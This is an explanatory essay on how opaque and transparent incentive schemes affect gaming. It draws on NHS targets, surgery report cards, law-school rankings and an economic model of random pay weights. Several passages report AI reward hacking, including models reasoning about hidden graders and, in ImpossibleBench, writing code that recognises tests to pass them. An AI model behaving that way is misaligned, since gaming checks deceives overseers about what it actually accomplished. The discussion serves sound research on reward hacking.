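# Comprehensible and opaque rewards, and how each affects gaming

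## What it means to understand a reward, and why it matters for gaming

An incentive scheme ties a reward, such as pay, a grade, a ranking or a numerical score, to what somebody does. Economists call the party that sets the reward the *principal* and the party it is meant to influence the *agent*. Examples include an employer and a salesperson, a health ministry and a hospital, and a company and the AI system it trains. The principal usually cannot observe what it cares about, so it rewards a measurable substitute, called a *proxy*. The agent can then increase its reward by doing more of what the principal wanted or by raising the proxy in some other way. Economists call the second *gaming*. Agents understand some incentive schemes better than others, and this affects how much they game them.

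*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) illustrates the problem with a school course. A teacher wants students to learn the material but sees only a test score and a homework score, and computes the grade as a weighted sum of the two. Studying raises both scores. Cheating on the test raises only the test score, and looking up answers online raises only the homework score. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each score, while an hour on either shortcut adds 3 points to one of them. If the two scores count equally, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the grade and an hour of cheating adds 1.5, so a student who cares only about the grade will study. If the teacher changes the weights so that the test counts for 90 per cent, cheating adds 2.7 points and studying still adds 2, so the same student will cheat.

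Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, list several forms of gaming: shifting effort from valuable work that is hard to measure to work that is easy to measure, using classification rules to improve apparent performance, and changing the timing of actions to catch a temporarily high reward. But an agent who responds to a reward is not necessarily gaming it. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, contrasts an applicant who switches schools to get a better class rank with one who studies more. Both change the data the college sees, but only the applicant who studies becomes a better candidate.

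### Five ways a reward can be opaque

A reward is *comprehensible* when the agent knows the rule behind it well enough to predict what a given action will earn, and *opaque* when the agent cannot predict this. The prediction can fail in at least five ways.

The simplest kind of opaque reward is one whose rule is secret. For *The Invisible Cage* (2021), Rahman spent more than three years studying an online marketplace for freelance work that had adopted such a reward. Rahman explains in a post on the blog Marxist Sociology, *opaque algorithms are creating an invisible cage for platform workers* (2021), that freelancers had found the old ratings easy to game and that nearly all of them had close to five stars, which made the ratings useless for telling them apart. The platform replaced the ratings with a score and kept its criteria secret. At the end of a project, some freelancers then saw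 their score rise, some saw it fall although they could find nothing that had gone wrong, and some saw no change.

A principal can also publish everything except the result of a random draw. The agent knows which indicators might count, but learns only afterwards which of them set the reward. Ederer and colleagues analyse a pay contract with random weights that works this way. Exams with unseen questions are similar, because students know the syllabus but not which part of it will come up.

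A principal can also withhold timing. A driver may know the exact speed limit and fine but not know on which road or day the police will measure speeds.

A complex reward can be opaque even when nothing about it is hidden. Ederer and colleagues point out that a principal could try to deter gaming with an elaborate pay formula, and that agents would find it hard to understand. People can misunderstand even a simple published rule. Podimata describes work on people who see a decision rule but misjudge how heavily it weighs each feature, so they either do more than they need to pass or fall short.

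Finally, the agent may have no concept of the reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions a program that learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. It circled endlessly, crashing into targets that gave points, and never finished the race. A program like this can collect a high score without representing the score or knowing that one exists. It would behave the same way whether the principal published the scoring rule or kept it secret.

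Whether a rule is public is thus a poor guide to whether the agent understands it. Even a secret rule is opaque only while the agent's guesses about it are bad. Kleinberg and Raghavan doubt that secrecy is a robust defence, because people can infer a good deal about a rule from the decisions it produces. They add that secrecy favours insiders, who know how the system works, over outsiders. Podimata notes that people seldom have full information about the rules used to judge them, and covers research in which they learn the missing parts from their peers. Language models can guess too. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for models that write software, describes cases in which a model reasons about hidden tests and how grading works before it settles on its final code.

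### Why uncertainty discourages a deliberate trick

The case for opaque rewards starts from the observation that an agent can deliberately game a reward only if it believes a particular action will earn it.

Suppose a trick requires effort, risk or money that the agent values at 4, and brings in 10 if one particular indicator determines the reward. An agent who knows that this indicator counts gains 6 from the trick and will use it. If the reward instead depends on any one of four indicators, each with equal probability, the expected reward from the trick falls to a quarter of 10, or 2.5. The agent would then lose 1.5 on average and is better off not using the trick, even though the principal has not detected or punished anyone.

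In general, a trick with cost *c* and prize *G* is worth trying when the probability *p* that it hits the right indicator satisfies *pG* > *c*, which here means *p* > 0.4. With two candidate indicators, the trick still earns 1 on average, so opacity does not deter the agent. With three, it loses about 0.67. The trick becomes profitable again if a rumour rules out two of the four indicators. It also becomes profitable with all four in play if the principal doubles the prize to 20, since a quarter of 20 is 5, above the cost of 4. These figures assume a *risk-neutral* agent, who is indifferent between a gamble and a certain payment equal to its average. A *risk-averse* agent prefers the certain payment and would give up the trick somewhat sooner.

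The argument also depends on honest work improving more indicators than the trick does. Suppose honest work costs 5 and improves all four indicators, as studying improves both the test and the homework, so that it nets 5 whichever indicator counts. An agent who knows which one counts prefers the trick, which nets 6, but an agent who doesn't know prefers honest work, because the trick then has an expected loss of 1.5. If a trick raises all four indicators together, however, uncertainty about which one counts offers no protection, just as hiding the contents of an exam doesn't stop a student from bribing the examiner.

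Repetition also weakens the argument, at least when the rule is secret but fixed. An agent with one trick for each indicator can try them in turn. In the worst case, the first three fail and the fourth succeeds, leaving the agent down 6 overall. It now knows the rule, so it gains 6 on the fifth occasion to break even and profits on every occasion after that. The principal can prevent this by redrawing the indicator each time, because past results then carry no information about the next draw.

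### Exploits found by trial and error

An agent who experiments in this way chooses each trick and understands the result, but a system can game a reward without doing either. In *reinforcement learning*, a system makes many attempts at a task. A *grader*, which may be a set of tests, another model or a person, scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The system never has to predict a score. If an exploit occasionally turns up by chance and scores well, training will make it more common. The boat found its circle of targets this way, and could not have described what it had found.

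Researchers call gaming by a trained AI system *reward hacking*. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in the evaluation of language models, describes it as improving a measured objective by exploiting what the measure leaves out or gets wrong, and stresses that the explanation requires no malicious agent. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) proposes that the score compresses a rich goal into something simpler, and that heavy optimization exploits whatever was lost. This is a hypothesis, but it fits Goodhart's law, the observation in economics that a measure becomes less informative once people aim at it. There is some evidence that reinforcement learning makes the problem worse. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a benchmark on which the language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited the reward at a rate of 0.6 per cent, and R1-Zero, a version of it with additional reinforcement learning,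 at 13.9 per cent. The comparison covers one pair of models under one protocol, and the survey treats it as only suggestive.

Secrecy does little against trial and error, because the score reveals what the principal meant to withhold. Randomness does more. If the principal draws one of four indicators for every attempt, the trick brings in 2.5 on average, whether or not anyone has calculated it. But this deters a blind learner only if the cost of 4 is also subtracted from the score. If a trick neither lowers the score nor displaces anything better, training will reinforce it for the 2.5.

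Researchers disagree about how far trained systems resemble the boat. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that reward instills habits in a deep-learning agent, which will not come to value the reward signal primarily and for its own sake. A later post on the forum LessWrong, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, records an objection from the essayist Gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The disagreement matters for opacity because a system that aims at reward, unlike one that only has habits, has a use for information about the grader. Hiding that information may therefore change what a reward-seeking system does.

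Højmark and colleagues call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it represents the grader internally and acts on its beliefs about what earns a high score. They measure this by changing those beliefs and observing how much the behaviour changes in response. By this definition, the boat hacks its reward without seeking it. A reward-seeker may do entirely honest work wherever it believes the grader rewards honest work, which makes it hard to distinguish from a model motivated to help. The trait can also vary with the setting. The same model might follow ordinary habits in conversation but reason about graders in programming tasks that resemble its training. Højmark and colleagues separate reward-seeking from *metagaming*, which is reasoning about feedback or oversight that goes beyond the immediate scenario. A model can metagame without seeking reward if it reasons at length about how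 its overseers will judge it and then ignores the conclusion.

### The cost to honest effort

Honest effort also depends on predicting what will be rewarded. Suppose the principal wants one of four things and the agent doesn't know which. Work on any of them takes effort worth 4 and earns a reward of 10 if it is the right one. The agent's expected loss is 1.5, the same as for the trick, so a sensible agent does nothing. Kleinberg and Raghavan similarly point out that a rule that an agent's behaviour cannot affect is impossible to game but also cannot encourage anything.

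Risk aversion adds to the disadvantages of opaque rewards. *Opaque Contracts* (2023) models a firm that stays vague about its bonuses. The firm gains by creating a gap between the bonus employees expect and the one they get, but risk-averse employees respond to the uncertainty by doing less, which reduces that gain. Opacity also affects some people more than others. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) compares pupils facing a high-stakes test with drivers deciding whether to speed. He concludes that the school should announce exactly what the test requires if pupils find learning difficult, because these pupils may well not prepare at all if they have to prepare for everything.

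Even the most successful of Rahman's freelancers could not work out the secret score, and one compared it to a grade based on unknown criteria, asking "how are you supposed to improve?" Some experimented, while others cut back their activity on the platform. Some of those who depended on it for work and had seen their scores fall tried to move clients elsewhere, which earned the platform nothing. In *Invisible cages*, a dissertation on the same kind of marketplace, Rahman used "superstitious reactivity" to describe the behaviour of people who could never verify whether their actions had affected their success.

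The same trade-off appears with language models. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) gave models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to nearly zero. This is partly because a model can hardly satisfy a test that contradicts the instructions if it cannot see the test, so the result is little evidence of whether the models had become less inclined to cheat. Hiding the tests also made the models worse at the ordinary versions of the tasks. When the models could read the tests but not edit them, ordinary performance recovered, but some cheating remained possible, such as writing code that recognises a particular test and returns the expected answer.

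## Published scores for hospitals and law schools, and the argument over secrecy

In 1830 the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, writing on the selection of civil servants, argued that candidates should not be able to foresee which part of the syllabus an examination would cover. This uncertainty, he wrote in a passage quoted by Ederer and colleagues, would make "aptitude of equal necessity in relation to every part". But he wanted the public to see results. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) traces the practice of publishing an institution's performance back at least to his plans for prisons in the 1790s.

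Governments and publishers have often scored hospitals and universities on indicators that the institutions knew about in advance, and some institutions responded by gaming the indicators.

### The English star ratings

From 2001 the Department of Health gave each organisation in England's National Health Service (NHS) an annual rating of zero to three stars. The rating condensed about 50 kinds of targets, including a small set of "key targets", into one figure. Managers of badly rated organisations risked being publicly shamed and losing their jobs, while three stars brought praise and more freedom from oversight.

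Reported performance improved greatly. In 2002, 23 per cent of patients spent more than four hours in accident and emergency (A&E) departments, but between April and June 2004 only 5.3 per cent did. In 1999–2000 some ambulance services reached only 40 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and three years later the worst of them reached nearly 70 per cent. By March 2003 almost nobody on the waiting list in England had officially waited more than 12 months for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10 per cent of patients on the list in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings.

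Some of this improvement was false. Ambulance services had to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and the health inspectorate found evidence that a third of them had "corrected" their response times. In accurate records, the number of calls falls unevenly as response times lengthen, but the suspicious records showed a spike at eight minutes, which suggests that staff had reclassified responses of between eight and nine minutes. The services also differed in which calls they counted, with some classing fewer than 10 per cent of their emergency calls as life-threatening and others more than 50 per cent, and the rules did not make clear when the clock started.

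A&E departments had more ways to game their targets. Surveys by the British Medical Association found that hospitals commonly drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring their performance. Some hospitals made patients wait in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Another target required hospitals to admit emergency patients to a bed within 12 hours, and some met it by putting trolleys in hallways and counting them as beds. Officially, 96 per cent of patients spent less than four hours in A&E in 2004–05, but only 77 per cent of patients in an independent survey said they had. Gaming may not explain the whole gap, because many hospitals were also using old and unreliable recording systems.

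Hospitals falsified waiting lists as well. In 2001 the National Audit Office reported that nine NHS organisations had improperly adjusted theirs, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Some staff were following incorrect procedures, while others appear to have manipulated the figures deliberately. In 2002 the Audit Commission spot-checked 41 organisations and found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three.

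One of the most harmful responses required no false records. A large hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years.

Bevan and Hood conclude that a significant minority of organisations gamed the targets, between 7 and 33 per cent in the studies they cite. Nobody audited the data systematically, so they could not say how much of the improvement was real. Bevan (2009), in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?*, argues that they had not, and that they had produced real improvements in care. The debate continued after the star ratings ended. Edwards and Black (2023), in *Targets*, accept that targets can work but discuss new evidence that an 18-week treatment standard had unintended effects on how doctors refer patients.

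It is harder to say how much of the gaming happened because managers understood the score. Many of the tricks depended on knowing the details of the measurement. Managers can cancel operations for the measurement period only if they know the dates, and they can safely neglect follow-up appointments only if they know those appointments don't count. Bevan and Hood think publishing the targets in real time made gaming worse.

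The timing of the evidence complicates this conclusion. *Targets, inspections, and transparency* (Bevan and Hood, 2004) reports that in the first two years of the ratings, managers knew the government's priorities and the key targets but not exactly how it would assess them. The third year was the first in which the inspectorate published a list of targets while the year was still under way. But three of the nine organisations that the National Audit Office caught in 2001 had been adjusting their waiting lists for about three years or more, so they had started before the ratings existed and knew without a formula that long waits looked bad. The ambulance target, by contrast, had existed since 1996, but response times improved dramatically only after it became a key target in the ratings. The ambulance services already knew the rule, so the main change was how much was at stake.

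### Report cards for heart surgery

New York and Pennsylvania published report cards on the results of coronary bypass operations. *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients*, a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that supporters expected the cards to help patients find the best doctors and to give hospitals a reason to improve. Sceptics expected doctors to turn away the patients most likely to die.

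Bevan and Hood put the death rate for surgery at about 2 per cent. A surgeon who performs 100 operations a year would therefore expect two deaths, and a third would raise the surgeon's rate by half, which makes it tempting to turn high-risk patients away. Statisticians can adjust the figures for how ill the patients were, but only using what the records contain. A surgeon who has examined a patient often knows more than the records show, and can turn away those who are sicker than they appear on paper.

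*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2002) examined national data on patients at risk of heart surgery who were covered by Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for older people. It found that the report cards led hospitals and doctors to select their patients, but also improved the matching of patients with hospitals. On balance, patients used more medical resources and had worse health outcomes, and the harm fell particularly on sicker patients. A University of Bristol summary of the study adds that hospitals performed fewer bypass operations on severely ill patients and gave them less effective treatments that the report cards did not cover. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had reduced welfare, at least in the short run.

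This is good evidence that publishing results can cause gaming, but weaker evidence about opaque rewards, because the study compares surgeons who had a public score with surgeons who had no public score to protect. If the states had published the results but hidden how they adjusted for risk, surgeons would still have known that a death counted against them. They might even have become more cautious, because they could not be sure of getting credit for taking a difficult case.

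### The law-school ranking

The magazine U.S. News ranks American law schools by a published formula. In 2013 the formula gave 40 per cent of the weight to a school's reputation for quality, 25 per cent to how selective it was, 20 per cent to its graduates' success in finding jobs and 15 per cent to faculty resources. A dean can use weights like these to decide where to spend money. If all four components use the same scale, a school that raises its selectivity score by 4 points gains 1 point overall, but would have to raise its faculty resources score by almost 7 points to gain as much.

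Ederer and colleagues describe several ways in which law schools exploited the ranking. Some cut the number of full-time students to raise the median admission-test score and median grades of those who remained. Some created make-work jobs for their graduates to raise the number employed. Schools also advertised their professors' research heavily to U.S. News. These examples don't show how common the practices were, so the evidence is weaker than for the NHS.

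Some law scholars argued that a more opaque method would reduce gaming, and in 2010 U.S. News signalled that it would stop being "totally transparent about key methodology details". However, it was still publishing the four main weights in 2013.

### Making assessment less predictable

Bevan and Hood had proposed something similar for the NHS in 2004, soon after Bevan left the health inspectorate, where he had directed the office that handled performance information. They wanted to keep targets, which they called the worst system of control except for all the others, adapting Churchill's remark about democracy. They suggested inspecting without notice, making it hard for managers to find out in advance who would assess them, and leaving some uncertainty about the targets and ratings.

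Bevan and Hood compare uncertainty about how performance will be measured to an unseen examination. They illustrate it with a story, probably apocryphal, about a Soviet nail factory that made only enormous nails because its target was set in tonnes. If the manager had not known whether planners would count tonnes or nails, making only enormous nails would have been risky. Ederer and colleagues later turned this idea into a formal model of pay.

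In their 2006 article, Bevan and Hood propose that assessment be transparent "in process and in retrospect but not in real time". The government would explain beforehand how it would choose the measures and reveal afterwards which ones it had used. They compare this to a lottery, whose organisers can publish the whole procedure without revealing the winning numbers in advance. The government would have to choose again each year, because otherwise the measures it revealed for one year would give away the next year's.

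The article's strongest example is Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who killed at least 215 of his patients between 1975 and 1998. A statistical check on deaths among doctors' patients, applied to historical data, would have identified him in 1988. But Shipman appears to have been able to stop killing when he thought he was under suspicion. Bevan and Hood think that if he had known the threshold for raising an alarm, he would probably have kept deaths below it.

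Bevan and Hood also recognise that unpredictability has drawbacks. Organisations that know the date of an inspection examine themselves carefully beforehand, and this benefit would disappear if every visit were a surprise. Managers who cannot tell what the government will assess may become fatalistic and treat the rating as a lottery, instead of planning and leading. Bevan and Hood therefore wanted more randomness only as one part of a mixture of controls.

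Their proposal would work better against some of the NHS tricks than others. Random measurement dates would make it harder for hospitals to bring in extra staff just for the week being measured, and neglecting follow-up appointments would be risky if these might count. But uncertainty about targets would do little to stop an ambulance service from altering its records, because staff who can rewrite one figure can usually rewrite others. Bevan and Hood recommend independent audits of the data and more inspection in person, which address falsification more directly.

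### When disclosure leads to harmful gaming

Organisations often cite gaming as a reason for keeping their rules secret. The American tax authority, for example, hides both the formula it uses to select tax returns for audit and the scores it gives to individual taxpayers. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, object that those who make this argument seldom explain how people would actually game the rule. They are law professors and write mainly about algorithms that make decisions about individuals, such as whether to grant a loan or parole. They argue that disclosing something about a decision rule can seriously increase harmful gaming only if four conditions hold together:

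1. The proxy is a weak one, which leaves a gap between what the rule measures and what the decision-maker ideally wants to know.
2. The disclosure concerns features that people can change.
3. Changing these features is worth the cost, both individually and in combination.
4. The change improves the proxy without making the person more deserving of a good decision.

If any of the conditions fails, they say, the risk of gaming is a poor argument for secrecy. Suppose an employer prefers tall applicants for a job stocking shelves. A short applicant who learns of this preference cannot game it, because she cannot change her height, but she can argue that short people are better at stocking the lower shelves. People can also be deterred from gaming a rule by the problems it would cause them. A drug smuggler who learns that the police look for plane tickets bought with cash at the last minute could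 book early and use a credit card, but doing so might leave a trail or disrupt the business.

All four conditions hold for some parts of the law-school ranking. The proxies are weak, because students' admission test scores are poor evidence of what the school will teach them, and a count of employed graduates can include jobs the school created just to raise the count. A school can change both figures, since it decides how many students to admit and whom to hire. A smaller class brings in less tuition, and the school must pay the graduates it hires, but some schools made these changes anyway, which suggests they thought a better rank was worth the money. Finally, neither change improves the education the school provides.

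But the fourth condition fails when a school responds to the same published weights by helping its graduates find lasting careers. Its placement score rises because it is serving its students better. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of a borrower who learns what goes into a credit score, starts paying debts on time, and so probably becomes safer to lend to. Theorists have also shown that publishing a decision rule can sometimes reduce its errors.

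More controversially, Cofone and Strandburg argue that even fooling a rule can be beneficial if the rule is wrong. They imagine a parole system that is meant to detain only people likely to commit violent crimes but uses the risk of any rearrest as its proxy. A prisoner who is not violent but has a drug addiction might hide the addiction and go free. Her deception leads to the decision the system should have made. Job applicants who change their names to avoid racial bias in a screening program likewise correct an error.

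Cofone and Strandburg point out that an organisation can publish the features it uses but not their weights. They think this would often make gaming difficult even if people could easily change the features. The law-school ranking is a hard case for this suggestion. Any dean can guess that higher test scores and more employed graduates will help, so hiding the weights would leave deans unsure which trick would help most, but an easy trick would still be worthwhile. Cofone and Strandburg accept that people will expect some obviously relevant features to count, and say that only detailed information about how those features count can then increase gaming. For a law school, the valuable details include which students are counted in the median and what qualifies as a job.

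Institutions can also meet the four conditions more easily than the people Cofone and Strandburg mostly discuss. A prisoner cannot alter an arrest record, and a loan applicant can seldom change several features at once. A hospital produces much of its own data, faces the same assessment every year and can assign staff to improve its score. Cofone and Strandburg's doubts about gaming are therefore more convincing for parole and credit than for star ratings.

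### Secrecy that protects the principal

An organisation that uses a weak proxy can have its own reason for secrecy. It can truthfully say that disclosure would cause gaming, since weak proxies are the easiest to game, but secrecy also hides how weak the proxy is. Cofone and Strandburg suggest replacing the proxy instead. They imagine a software company that screens applicants by their subscriptions to computer magazines, which anybody can buy. If the company switched to grades in software engineering courses, and these predicted performance reasonably well, it could announce the change and benefit when applicants studied harder.

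*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, a later article by Cofone and Strandburg (2026), develops this suspicion into a theory. It treats those who make decisions about others as agents of the public who have interests of their own. A decision maker that acts as the principal in dealing with a hospital or an applicant is therefore also an agent, and it may use secrecy to hide bias or careless design. New York City, for instance, does not tell parents how it generates the random numbers in its school admissions lottery. Officials defend this by citing trade secrets and the risk that parents would game the system. Cofone and Strandburg argue that nobody should accept such claims at face value.

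The NHS provides some support for this view. Ministers wanted the star ratings to show improvement, and Bevan and Hood remark that a suspicious reader could see the lack of systematic audits as a way to avoid finding evidence of gaming. Unpredictable weights could have made this problem worse, because a government that chose the weights after seeing the results could choose the ones that made its own record look best. If the government instead drew the weights at random, using a procedure it had published in advance, it would lose that freedom and hospitals still couldn't predict the weights.

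Cofone and Strandburg propose giving different information to different audiences. An organisation would show only an auditor or oversight body the details that people could exploit. It would tell the public how often its decisions were wrong, in which direction and for which groups, since nobody can use these figures to get an undeserved decision. If the errors fell much more heavily on one group, or were mostly of one kind, the law would presume that the organisation should disclose more unless it could justify keeping the rest secret.

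## A pay contract that hides which task will count

Bevan and Hood's comparison with an unseen exam assumes that people who cannot predict an assessment will prepare for all of it. Ederer and colleagues built a mathematical model of pay that can be used to check when this holds. In the model, a contract with random weights can get an employee to do both halves of a job when every simple published contract fails. But it works only if the employee dislikes risk, and the employer has to pay more to compensate for that risk.

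### The multitask problem

The model extends one that the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published in 1991, in which an employee privately decides how to divide effort among several tasks. If the tasks compete for the same time and energy, a higher bonus on one usually draws effort away from the rest. Economists call this the effort-substitution problem. It can give an employer a reason to keep bonuses low even for work it can measure well, because a large bonus for that work would reduce the effort spent on work it can't measure well.

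Holmström and Milgrom also stressed the equal compensation principle. An employee will work on two tasks only if an extra unit of effort on each pays equally well for the trouble it causes. If one task is 1.2 times as troublesome as the other, its bonus must also be 1.2 times as high. Otherwise the employee can do better by shifting effort between them.

An employer can apply this principle only if it knows which task the employee finds harder. Ederer and colleagues study the case where only the employee knows.

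### Two salespeople the firm cannot tell apart

Suppose a firm needs a salesperson to win new customers and to look after existing ones. It will hire either Ann, who finds winning customers easier, or Ben, who finds looking after them easier. The two are equally likely to get the job, and the firm can't tell which of them it has hired. If *e*₁ is the effort that goes into new customers and *e*₂ the effort that goes into service, the cost of the work to each of them, in money, is:

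Ann: ½(*e*₁ + λ*e*₂)²

Ben: ½(λ*e*₁ + *e*₂)²

The number λ, which is at least 1, is the ratio of the harder task's cost to the easier one's. The firm knows λ but not which task is harder. With λ = 1.2, one unit of effort on new customers costs Ann 0.5, while one unit on service costs her 0.72. Because of the squaring, each additional unit of effort costs more than the last. But the ratio between the tasks stays the same, so Ann doesn't tire of her easier task any faster than of work in general.

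The firm sees a score for each task, equal to the effort plus a random error. It wants both tasks done, and Ederer and colleagues write its benefit as

(δ × the lower effort + the higher effort) / (δ + 1),

where δ measures how much the firm needs balance. If δ = 1, only the total matters. If δ = 3, an effort of 0.2 on each task is worth 0.2 to the firm, while 0.4 on one task and nothing on the other is worth only 0.1. An even split is efficient whenever δ is larger than λ, meaning that the firm's need for balance outweighs the employee's preference for one task. The firm cannot simply pay for the benefit, because nobody could verify it, and the model assumes that coordination problems prevent the firm from giving each task to a different person.

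Gaming is mild in this model. Ann does real work and reports it honestly, but she puts more of her effort into the easier task than is efficient. She is more like the eye hospital that neglected its follow-up appointments than the ambulance services that altered their records.

### Why no published menu works

Ederer and colleagues call a contract transparent if the employee knows the weights when choosing how to work. They restrict the firm to linear contracts, which pay a fixed salary plus a constant rate per point on each score.

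If the firm pays 1 per point on each score, Ann earns the same for either kind of work and finds service harder, so she does no service, while Ben does only service.

The firm could easily solve this problem if it knew it had hired Ann. It would pay 1 per point for new customers and 1.2 per point for service, which would exactly make up for the extra trouble of service. Ann would then be indifferent to how she divided her effort. Ederer and colleagues assume that an indifferent employee does what the employer prefers, so Ann would split her effort evenly. This assumption favors published contracts, since random weights never leave the employee indifferent.

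A firm that doesn't know whom it has hired might offer a menu of two contracts, the one just described for Ann and a mirror image for Ben that pays 1.2 for new customers and 1 for service, and let the employee choose. But each would choose the contract meant for the other. Under her own contract, Ann can gain at most 0.5, by earning a bonus of 1 for work that costs her 0.5. Under Ben's, she can drop service, put 1.2 units of effort into new customers and earn 1.44 for work that costs her 0.72, which leaves her with 0.72. Ben gains in the same way by taking Ann's contract.

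The firm could try to draw Ann back to her contract by adding 0.25 to its fixed salary. The contract would then be worth 0.75 to her, and she would choose it. But it would also be worth 0.97 to Ben, who would earn the higher rate for the work he finds easier, while his own contract would be worth only 0.5 to him. He would take Ann's contract too, and do only service.

No choice of rates and salaries avoids this. To make Ann willing to do both tasks, her contract has to pay more for service, and that makes it worth more to Ben than to her. Ben's contract is likewise worth more to Ann. Write Ann(A) for what Ann gains from her own contract, Ann(B) for what she gains from Ben's, and similarly for Ben. A menu that worked would have to satisfy

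Ann(A) ≥ Ann(B) > Ben(B) ≥ Ben(A) > Ann(A).

Each "≥" means that someone values their own contract at least as much as the other one, and each ">" means that a contract is worth more to the person it wasn't meant for. Together they imply that Ann's contract is worth more to her than it is, which is impossible. So no menu of transparent linear contracts gets both Ann and Ben to work on both tasks.

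The firm has to compromise by either letting both Ann and Ben specialise or getting balanced work from only one of them. To get balanced work from Ben, for example, it must overpay Ann so that she doesn't take his contract. Ederer and colleagues show that the overpayment is worthwhile only if the firm needs balance badly enough.

The problem doesn't fade as the employee's preference weakens. If both tasks are equally burdensome, equal rates make the employee willing to split effort evenly. But if one is 1 per cent more burdensome, equal rates get no work on it, and even the best menu leaves the firm distinctly worse off than when the tasks were equally burdensome. Published contracts are just as fragile when the firm misjudges λ. A rate of 1.2 for service will get no service from Ann if λ is actually 1.21.

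### Letting a coin choose the weights

Under what Ederer and colleagues call *ex ante randomization*, the firm commits, before the employee starts work, to choosing between two linear pay formulas by flipping a fair coin. One formula pays β per point for new customers and *k* times β per point for service, and the other swaps the rates. The employee knows β, *k* and the odds, but has to work without knowing which formula will apply. The number *k* lies between −1 and 1, and the lower it is, the more the employee's pay depends on the coin flip.

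With β = 1 and *k* = 0, one score earns 1 per point and the other earns nothing. If Ann works only on new customers, she gets a bonus only if the coin lands on new customers. She can protect herself by also doing some service work, which earns her a bonus if the coin lands on service. Ederer and colleagues describe this as self-insurance.

How much service Ann does depends on how much pay she must give up in the lucky case to protect herself in the unlucky one. A unit of effort on service is 1.2 times as burdensome as a unit on new customers, so if she shifts effort to service without increasing the total burden, she gains 1/1.2, or 0.83, in the unlucky case for every 1 she gives up in the lucky one. She keeps shifting effort as long as extra money is worth more than 1.2 times as much to her in the unlucky case. The model measures her dislike of risk by a number *r*, which is zero for a risk-neutral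 person. Extra money is worth exp(*r* × *d*) times as much in the unlucky case, where *d* is the difference between her pay in the two cases. In this example *d* is the gap between her two efforts, so she stops when exp(*r* × gap) = 1.2, which happens when the gap equals 0.18 divided by *r*.

Two equations give the general solution for an employee who works on both tasks. With *E* for effort on the easier task and *H* for effort on the harder one, they are

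(1) *E* + λ*H* = β(1 + *k*) / (λ + 1)

(2) exp[*r*β(1 − *k*)(*E* − *H*)] = (λ − *k*) / (1 − *k*λ).

The left side of the first equation is the employee's aggregate effort, which counts each unit on the harder task λ times because that task is λ times as hard. Whichever way the coin falls, one task earns β and the other earns *k*β, so the sum of the two rates, β(1 + *k*), determines how hard the employee works overall. Risk aversion appears only in the second equation, which determines how the employee divides the effort between the tasks. When *k* = 0 and β = 1, the second equation reduces to the rule that Ann used above.

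With λ = 1.2, *k* = 0 and β = 1, aggregate effort is 1/2.2, or about 0.45. If *r* = 1, the gap is 0.18, and solving the two equations gives efforts of about 0.31 and 0.12. The table shows how the split changes with risk aversion. All its figures are calculated from the model's equations, and Ederer and colleagues do not report them.

| Contract | Risk aversion (*r*) | Effort on the easier task | Effort on the harder task |
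|---|---|---|---|
| Published: 0.45 per point on each score | any | 0.45 | 0 |
| Random: 1 per point on one score | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Random: 1 per point on one score | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| Random: 1 per point on one score | 1 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Random: 1 per point on one score | 2 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Random: 1 per point on one score | 10 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

The published contract in the first row is a fair comparison because it produces the same aggregate effort as the random contract does when the employee works on both tasks. But under the published contract, no employee works on the harder task.

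For a firm with δ = 3 and scores that measure effort exactly, the random contract is worth 0.062 after pay when *r* = 1, and 0.083 when *r* = 2. The best published menu is worth 0.049, and a firm that could tell Ann from Ben would earn 0.103. These figures are also calculated from the model's formulas. The random contract is worth more when the employee is more risk-averse. The firm has to compensate employees for risk, but more risk-averse employees balance their efforts more, so they bear less of it.

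Lowering *k* strengthens the incentive to balance effort. If *r* = 1 and the firm doubles β to 2 and sets *k* at −0.5, aggregate effort stays the same. The employee now earns 2 for each point on the score chosen by the coin flip and loses 1 for each point on the other. The employee responds with efforts of about 0.22 and 0.20, and the contract is worth 0.099 to the firm if the scores are exact.

But large rates magnify measurement errors. If the errors on the two scores are independent, they add five times as much variance to pay under the contract with the penalty as under the contract with *k* = 0. If each error has a variance of 0.02, the contract with the penalty is worth only 0.049, compared with 0.052 for the contract with *k* = 0 and 0.048 for the best published menu. The firm thus has to weigh balance against noise. Ederer and colleagues show that it should make the two weights more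 unequal when it needs balance more, and less unequal when independent errors in the scores are large.

### A risk-neutral employee ignores the coin

The second row of the table describes a risk-neutral employee, for whom earning 1 per point on one score, chosen at random with equal odds, is as good as earning a certain 0.5 per point on both. The employee therefore behaves as if the firm had published equal weights of 0.5, and puts all the effort into the easier task. Ederer and colleagues prove this for any cost ratio above 1, so random weights don't deter a risk-neutral employee from this kind of gaming.

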